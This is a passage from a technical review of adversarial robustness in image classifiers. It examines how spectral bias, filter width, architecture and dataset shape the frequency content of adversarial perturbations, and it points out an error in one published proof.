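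This example also bears on a disagreement between researchers cited by Fridovich-Keil et al., some of whom argue that smooth functions guarantee robustness and others that a robust model has to be more complex than an ordinary one. The maximum slope is 2.83 for $f_1$ and 3.14 for $f_2$, so a guarantee based on the maximum slope would favour $f_1$, with a radius of 0.354 against 0.318. But the true radius of $f_2$ is larger, because $f_2$ is flat around each grid point and steep only between points. Networks with higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied in a similar way, slowly within classes and quickly between them, but Fridovich-Keil et al. left measuring adversarially robust networks to future work.

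Sanyal et al. trained ReLU networks on clusters of points in the plane and compared the networks' decision boundaries with those of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the class of the closest training example. The networks' boundaries were much simpler and passed closer to the data. Adversarial training made them more winding and moved them farther from the data. Sanyal et al. judged the complexity of these two-dimensional boundaries by eye.

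CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs with both fine and coarse class labels. A ResNet-50 trained on the fine labels, with its outputs combined into the coarse classes, had lower adversarial error than a ResNet-50 trained directly on the coarse labels, at every attack size tested. Separating the fine classes presumably requires a more complex function, but the finer labels also give the network more information about the images, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

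### Stopping early

If noise is the problem, stopping training early should help, because the network fits the noise late. In the grid example, stopping early could hurt if the network first learned something like the straight boundary of $f_1$ and needed more time to reach the boundary of $f_2$. It can also hurt without noise or spectral bias, as it did in the previous section for the two-layer linear convolutional network with large starting weights.

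Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied the order in which very wide networks learn robust and fragile features. In the lazy regime, a trained network's prediction is a sum of terms, one for each eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel on the training images, and they treated each term as a feature. A feature is useful if it classifies new images better than chance, and robust if some of that accuracy survives a one-step $\ell_\infty$ attack on the feature itself. They computed the features for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 cars and planes, using the kernels of several fully connected and convolutional architectures.

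A wide network learns the features with the largest eigenvalues first, and these tended to be robust. Many of the later ones were useful but fragile. Tsilivis and Kempe use this order to explain the apparent trade-off between robustness and accuracy during training. Citing the work on spectral bias, they associate the robust features with low function frequencies, but they did not measure function frequency. The same order would appear in a linear model, whose function frequency stays at zero. In that model, feature $i$ is a multiple of $p_i\cdot x$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th principal component of the images. The Euclidean distance from an image to the boundary of this feature is $|p_i\cdot x|$, which is typically largest for the components with the most variance, and a linear model learns those components first.

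Keeping only the robust features did not produce a kernel classifier that was both accurate and robust, which counts against the idea that stopping training at the right moment would be enough. Adversarial training of an ordinary convolutional network changed the kernel itself, and the kernel's top 20 eigenvalues held a larger share of its weight than after standard training.

An incompletely fitted model can also be more robust than its target function because it responds less to the input. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) proves this for a model with random, untrained hidden weights and a quadratic activation function. As the hidden weights align better with the target, the model's robustness falls toward the target's. A quadratic function has function frequency zero, so here too accuracy trades off against robustness without any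 change in function frequency.

### Changing the training algorithm

Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness For Two-Layer Neural Networks*, trained a sum of cosines, $\sum_k a_k\cos(\omega_k\cdot x+b_k)$, in two ways. Each $\omega_k$ in this network is a function frequency. The first method was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. The second, adaptive random Fourier features, randomly samples the $\omega_k$, favouring frequencies that are strong in the target, and then finds the amplitudes $a_k$ by least squares.

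They measured spectral bias on a target with a single input, $e^{-x^2/2}\,\mathrm{Si}(100x)$, where $\mathrm{Si}$ is the sine integral. This function jumps steeply near zero and ripples on either side. They chose a cutoff that divides the variance of the target equally between low and high frequencies, and calculated

$$\mathrm{SB}=\frac{\mathcal E_{\text{high}}-\mathcal E_{\text{low}}}{\mathcal E_{\text{high}}+\mathcal E_{\text{low}}},$$

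where $\mathcal E_{\text{high}}$ and $\mathcal E_{\text{low}}$ are the network's remaining errors above and below the cutoff. A value of 1 means that all the remaining error is at high frequencies, and 0 means that the error is evenly divided. With 1,024 neurons and 10,000 epochs, the network trained by SGD stayed close to 1, while the other reached about 0.

For robustness, they trained classifiers on MNIST with both methods until they had the same accuracy, then added Gaussian noise to the test images.

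| Noise added to | When training stopped | More accurate on noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random pixels | After 100 epochs | Adaptive random Fourier features |
| All 784 pixels | After 100 epochs | SGD |
| All 784 pixels | At the best accuracy on noisy validation images | Adaptive random Fourier features |

Results on CIFAR-10 were qualitatively the same. So the method with less spectral bias was more robust in two of the three tests, and changing the stopping time reversed the result for noise on all pixels. But Kammonen et al. measured spectral bias only on the one-dimensional target, so we don't know whether the image classifiers also differed in function frequency.

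Kammonen et al. describe the noise as an adversarial attack, but random noise is far weaker than a worst-case perturbation. For the linear classifier with weights of $\pm0.05$, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 typically changes the score by about 0.09, while an attack that follows the signs of the weights changes it by 4.8. A ranking under random noise therefore may not hold under a real attack, and they leave stronger attacks to later work.

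### Simplicity in large image models

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) fine-tuned the image encoders of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They trained on CIFAR-10 with settings meant to make the learned function simpler. In a ResNet-50, they replaced the ReLUs with a smoother activation, where a smaller $\beta$ means smoother (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the linear predictor). In a vision transformer, they rescaled the normalisation layers by a factor $\gamma$, where a smaller $\gamma$ means a simpler function.

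They measured simplicity in two ways. For the first, they moved from one image towards another of a different class and recorded how much the score varied along the path, which is similar to function frequency. For the second, they changed only the low or only the high image frequencies along the path, and divided the sensitivity to low frequencies by the sensitivity to high ones. The attack in the table is PGD, a standard multi-step attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03.

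| Model | Setting | Path measure | Low-to-high image-frequency ratio | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | $\beta=1.0$ (ReLU) | 0.31 | 1.59 | 96.0 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50 | $\beta=0.9$ | 0.31 | 2.01 | 96.2 | 40.7 |
| ResNet-50 | $\beta=0.8$ | 0.32 | 2.24 | 96.4 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 | $\beta=0.7$ | 0.31 | 2.39 | 96.7 | 26.6 |
| Transformer | $\gamma=1.5$ | 0.28 | 2.64 | 97.7 | 32.5 |
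| Transformer | $\gamma=1.2$ | 0.33 | 2.77 | 97.9 | 22.6 |
| Transformer | $\gamma=1.0$ | 0.32 | 3.18 | 98.1 | 21.7 |
| Transformer | $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.32 | 3.31 | 98.0 | 17.3 |

The simpler settings gave equal or better clean accuracy in most cases and lower accuracy under attack, which Chang et al. take as support for the view that robust classifiers need more complex boundaries. But the balance of image frequencies also differed between settings. For the ResNet-50, the path measure hardly changed while accuracy under PGD fell by 15 percentage points, so the table gives no evidence that function frequency caused the drop. The image-frequency ratio doesn't track robustness exactly either. In a ResNet-101, it was 0.57 at $\beta=1.0$ and 0.58 at $\beta=0.8$, while accuracy under PGD fell from 33.9% to 22.4%.

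The strength of the attacks is also in doubt. On the ResNet-50 with ReLUs, a one-step attack reduced accuracy to 54%, but BIM, which repeats the same kind of step, reduced it only to 88%. With suitable settings, a repeated attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a one-step attack. Smoother activations can give an attacker more useful gradients, so part of the apparent loss of robustness could come from more effective attacks on the smoother models. Under Pixle, an attack that uses only the model's scores, the transformer's accuracy stayed between 90.6% and 92.6% at all four settings.

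*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tests whether changes in a network's reliance on particular bands of image frequency predict gains in robustness. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) uses "spectral bias" to mean CLIP's sensitivity to middle and high image frequencies.

### The length of $k$ and its pattern

The gradient formula at the start of this section separates the two kinds of frequency. It writes $\nabla f(x)$ as a weighted sum of vectors $k$. The lengths of these vectors help determine how steep $f$ is, and spectral bias concerns when a network learns to use the longer ones. The vectors' patterns over the pixels determine what the perturbation looks like.

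For example, the gradient of $f(x)=\sin(s\,v\cdot x)$ is $s\cos(s\,v\cdot x)\,v$. Increasing $s$ brings the decision boundary closer to an image at a peak of $f$, but the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is still a multiple of $v$, which has 15 cycles per image width. If $u$ replaced $v$, the distance would be the same, but the perturbation would have one cycle per image width.

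## Does either result explain high-frequency adversarial perturbations?

Neither result alone explains why perturbations that fool convolutional image classifiers often carry much of their energy at high image frequencies. Fourier sparsity favours neither low nor high image frequencies, and spectral bias concerns function frequency rather than image frequency. Ortega Caro and colleagues argued that Fourier sparsity leads to high-frequency perturbations when combined with the narrow filters of practical networks. Their experiments support a link between narrow filters and high frequencies in networks trained on photographs, but their proof of that link contains an error.

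### How high the frequencies are

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran a PGD attack on every test image and averaged the Fourier spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. For an ordinarily trained network, the average spectrum was roughly flat. They describe the perturbations as concentrated at high frequencies only "relative to the statistics of natural images", because natural images have little power at high frequencies. In a 32 × 32 image, a flat spectrum puts 92% of its energy into waves with more than four cycles horizontally or vertically. If the power of photographs falls with frequency $q$ as $1/|q|^2$, only about 38% of their variation lies in those waves.

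The perturbations against an adversarially trained network moved to low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. Changing the training procedure was therefore enough to change the perturbations' frequencies.

An $\ell_\infty$ attack also adds some high frequencies itself, because it takes the signs of the gradient. The signs of a slow wave form a square wave, which has about 19% of its energy at three or more times the original frequency. This can't be the whole cause, since Ortega Caro et al. found similar spectra with $\ell_2$ attacks.

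Training can also lead a network to use high frequencies because they help it classify images. Yin et al. trained and tested ImageNet models on images containing only high frequencies, and the models reached 50% accuracy using detail that people can hardly see. According to Ortega Caro et al., Haohan Wang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that convolutional networks need high-frequency features to generalise well.

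### The narrow-filter argument

Ortega Caro et al. make a two-part argument. First, a convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients separately at each frequency, so training a convolutional network shapes the spectrum of $\beta$ directly. Second, by a form of the uncertainty principle, a narrow filter must spread over many frequencies. In a row of 32 pixels, a full-width filter can respond to a single frequency, while a three-pixel filter must respond to at least 30 of the 32.

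The paper concludes from this that stacking narrow filters pushes $\hat\beta$ towards high frequencies. Its theorem states that concentrating each filter's energy in fewer pixels increases the share of $\hat\beta$'s energy at high frequencies.

### Where the proof fails

The uncertainty principle forces a filter to spread over frequencies, but it doesn't force the filter to favour high ones. Consider the three-pixel average $w=\tfrac13(1,1,1)$ in a row of 32 pixels. Its response to a wave with $d$ cycles is proportional to

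$$\frac{1+2\cos(2\pi d/32)}{3},$$

which is 1 at $d=0$ and $-\tfrac13$ at $d=16$. It responds to every frequency, as the uncertainty principle requires, but 93% of its energy lies at eight cycles or fewer. The inequality in the proof sets a minimum for the energy that a three-pixel filter must have outside that range. Since it has to hold for this filter too, the minimum cannot exceed 7%.

Stacking two such filters gives

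$$\tfrac19(1,2,3,2,1),$$

with 99.3% of its energy at eight cycles or fewer. The stack is wider than one filter and favours low frequencies more strongly.

The proof rules this out by an invalid step. Write $\Omega$ for the set of low frequencies and $\hat w_\Omega$ for the part of $\hat w$ on those frequencies. For two filters, Ortega Caro et al. correctly use

$$\lVert\hat\beta_\Omega\rVert_2\le\lVert\hat w_{1,\Omega}\rVert_2\,\lVert\hat w_{2,\Omega}\rVert_2,$$

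and from this they infer the same inequality for shares of the total:

$$\frac{\lVert\hat\beta_\Omega\rVert_2}{\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_2}\le\frac{\lVert\hat w_{1,\Omega}\rVert_2}{\lVert\hat w_1\rVert_2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat w_{2,\Omega}\rVert_2}{\lVert\hat w_2\rVert_2}.$$

This inference would require $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_2$ to be at least $\lVert\hat w_1\rVert_2\lVert\hat w_2\rVert_2$, but the starting inequality, applied to all frequencies, shows that it is at most this product. In the example, $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_2$ is about a quarter of the product. Squaring the inferred inequality would limit the low-frequency share of the energy to $0.933^2$, or 87%, but the actual share is 99.3%.

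The journal version by Caro and colleagues restates the theorem in terms of filter width. Its supplementary proof takes the same step in slightly different words. Both versions also define $\beta$ as the convolution of the filters alone, whereas Gunasekar and colleagues include the output layer, which has one weight per pixel and can strengthen or weaken any frequency.

The theorem as stated is also false. For example, replacing a full-width filter that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ with a three-pixel average concentrates the energy in fewer pixels and moves it from the highest frequency to mostly low ones.

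### Why width alone can't favour high frequencies

For linear networks, the claim would fail even with a better proof. Multiplying each filter weight $w[k]$ by $(-1)^k$ shifts the filter's spectrum by half the frequency range. For example, the three-pixel average becomes $\tfrac13(1,-1,1)$, up to an overall sign, with 93% of its energy at eight cycles or more. Every narrow filter that favours low frequencies therefore has a counterpart of the same width that favours high frequencies.

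The symmetry extends to training. If we multiply every training image by a checkerboard of $+1$ and $-1$ and change the signs of the starting weights to match, a linear convolutional network gives the same scores, and its gradients change sign in the same pattern. At every step, its $\beta$ therefore equals the original network's $\beta$ times the checkerboard. Random starting weights are usually as likely to be positive as negative, so the altered start is as likely as the original. If narrow filters make a linear network lean towards high frequencies on photographs, they must make it lean equally towards low frequencies on photographs multiplied by the checkerboard.

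So the lean towards high frequencies must come from the filters and the images together, and there is a plausible mechanism. With small starting weights, a full-width filter concentrates on the frequencies that dominate the data, as in the experiments of Pinson and colleagues described earlier, and in photographs these are mostly low. A narrow filter can't concentrate as sharply because its response changes gradually from one frequency to the next, so some of its energy spills over to other frequencies. When the dominant frequencies are at the bottom of the range, the energy can only spill upwards. This explanation, which nobody has proved, keeps the uncertainty principle but makes the result depend on the data.

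### Filter width, weight sharing and hidden signals

To test the effect of filter width directly, Ortega Caro et al. trained linear convolutional networks with one or three hidden layers on greyscale CIFAR-10, using filters from 3 × 3 up to 32 × 32, the full width of the image. The share of $\hat\beta$'s energy outside a central window of low frequencies was larger for smaller filters, and the difference was greater in the deeper networks. Ortega Caro et al. say they chose the edge of the window arbitrarily because they were interested only in the trend.

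They also trained locally connected networks, which have equally narrow filters but a separate set of weights at every position. The uncertainty principle applies equally to these filters, but the networks had less energy at high frequencies than the convolutional ones, especially when deep. The effect therefore requires weight sharing as well as narrow filters.

The architectures differ most clearly in the experiment described earlier, with class signals hidden in separate frequency bands. The table shows the test accuracy (%) of linear networks with the signal in the medium or high band. Without the signal, these networks reach about 40%.

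| Linear network | Hidden layers | Signal in medium band | Signal in high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Fully connected | 3 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Full-width convolutional | 1 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Full-width convolutional | 3 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 1 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Locally connected | 3 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Narrow-filter convolutional | 1 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Narrow-filter convolutional | 3 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

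Full-width networks could represent a predictor that reads the signal, so their failure to use it must come from training.

The deep narrow-filter network's success is more striking because the high-band signal was 1,000 times weaker than the low-band one. If amplitudes in photographs are inversely proportional to frequency, the images themselves are only about six times weaker in the high band, so the signal was much harder to detect there.

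Depth matters greatly. With one hidden layer, the narrow-filter network was only about 12 points above its baseline. Depth may matter because the layers' gains multiply. Three successive filters that each amplify high frequencies tenfold relative to low ones amplify them a thousandfold together. A full-width network's gains also multiply, but it has to raise them separately at each frequency, whereas changing a few shared weights in a narrow filter raises them over a broad band.

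These experiments concern what the networks learn, and their link to adversarial perturbations is less direct. Caro et al. examined that link in networks trained without hidden signals. They measured the half-power frequency of $\beta$, below which half of its spectrum's energy lies. Networks with ReLUs have no single $\beta$, so for those they used the gradient of the score with respect to the image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, both this frequency and that of the perturbations that fooled the networks were higher for narrow-filter convolutional networks than for full-width or locally connected ones.

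On MNIST, Ortega Caro et al. found no difference between the architectures' perturbations, and Caro et al. found that FashionMNIST didn't fit the pattern either. These datasets have little useful high-frequency detail, but a bias built into narrow filters regardless of the data should have appeared on them too.

### The dataset as the cause

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that whether adversarial examples are high-frequency or low-frequency depends on the dataset. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and used a pretrained one for ImageNet. They measured which frequencies of a perturbation most affected the network's highest score. These were high frequencies for CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies for the other two datasets, even without adversarial training.

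On CIFAR-10, attacks restricted to a single frequency worked better at high frequencies against an ordinary network and at low frequencies against an adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training made the network more robust across the spectrum without reversing the pattern.

A third experiment shows how much accuracy on each dataset depends on low frequencies. Maiya et al. trained 36 networks per dataset on images with some frequencies randomly deleted, then tested them on intact images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter had little effect on accuracy for TinyImageNet or ImageNet.

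When Maiya et al. gave more weight to low-frequency perturbations during adversarial training on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the networks generally became more robust but less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because the training put too little weight on the high frequencies that matter for that dataset.

Maiya et al. show that the dataset matters, but they attribute the pattern to the dataset alone. They checked the architecture's effect by repeating the gradient measurement with VGG-16, another convolutional network with narrow filters, so their results don't cover networks with full-width filters or without convolutions. Ortega Caro et al. varied the architecture more widely and found different perturbation frequencies on the same dataset.

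Caro et al. accept that datasets influence which frequencies a network uses and propose that architecture does too. In the final version of their paper, the hypothesis applies to datasets in which high-frequency features matter for the task. This is close to what the checkerboard argument implies for linear networks, where the images determine which frequencies any bias favors.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by changing the model. It compares an ordinary model with one that takes more information from low frequencies. The perturbations against the low-frequency model were more concentrated at low frequencies. The paper concludes that both the dataset and the model's own frequency bias determine the perturbations' spectrum.

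### Networks without convolutions

Vision transformers are another test of the role of convolution. They cut an image into patches, convert each patch into a vector with one shared set of weights, and combine the vectors with attention.

Ortega Caro et al. trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 pixels. All reached about 80% test accuracy, and the researchers stopped training a comparison ResNet18 at about the same accuracy. Matching accuracy matters because perturbations gain high frequencies as training proceeds, as the ResNet18 experiment in an earlier section showed. The perturbations against every transformer had more energy at low frequencies than those against the ResNet18. Among the transformers, smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations.

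The shared patch weights amount to a convolution that moves one patch at a time. When Ortega Caro et al. gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies. But two of the three altered transformers were 4 to 5 points less accurate, which could account for part of the shift.

The architecture changed the pattern of the perturbations but left the networks just as vulnerable to an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255. The attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on every transformer and every time on the ResNet18.

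On ImageNet, Caro and colleagues compared twelve pretrained models. Perturbations against purely convolutional networks had the highest half-power frequencies, and those against transformers had the lowest. Hybrids of convolution and attention fell in between, as did networks that apply fully connected layers to patches. Perturbations against transformers with larger patches again had lower frequencies. But the transformers' accuracy also fell as the patches grew, from 85.8% at 8 × 8 to 80.7% at 32 × 32, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patch size as the CIFAR-10 one does.

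To find which frequencies of a perturbation reduce accuracy, Chen, Yang and colleagues built ordinary adversarial examples, removed the frequencies above a cutoff, and measured accuracy as they raised the cutoff (*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, 2025).

When images contained only frequencies below a low cutoff, four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified adversarial and clean images about equally well. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the adversarial images climbed to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the harm came from middle and high frequencies. Low and middle frequencies already harmed three transformers, which were 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones at the lowest cutoff. Chen et al. found the same contrast between convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with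 four different attacks.

This agrees with Ortega Caro et al. that architecture matters when the dataset is fixed. It is harder to reconcile with Maiya et al., who found that low to middle frequencies mattered most for a convolutional network on TinyImageNet. However, Maiya et al. restricted the attack to a frequency from the start, so the attacker could use the whole perturbation budget there, whereas Chen et al. started with an unrestricted perturbation and then removed part of it. A network may be vulnerable at low frequencies even if an unrestricted attack mostly uses others.

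This difference also affects Chen et al.'s suggestion that simply filtering out the middle and high frequencies can reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. They built their perturbations without taking the filter into account. Yin et al. had warned against this kind of defence, which others had tried with JPEG compression. They found that an ordinarily trained network is sensitive to noise at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who searches for low-frequency perturbations should find them easily. Faghri et al.'s low-frequency attacks did succeed, but only with larger perturbations.
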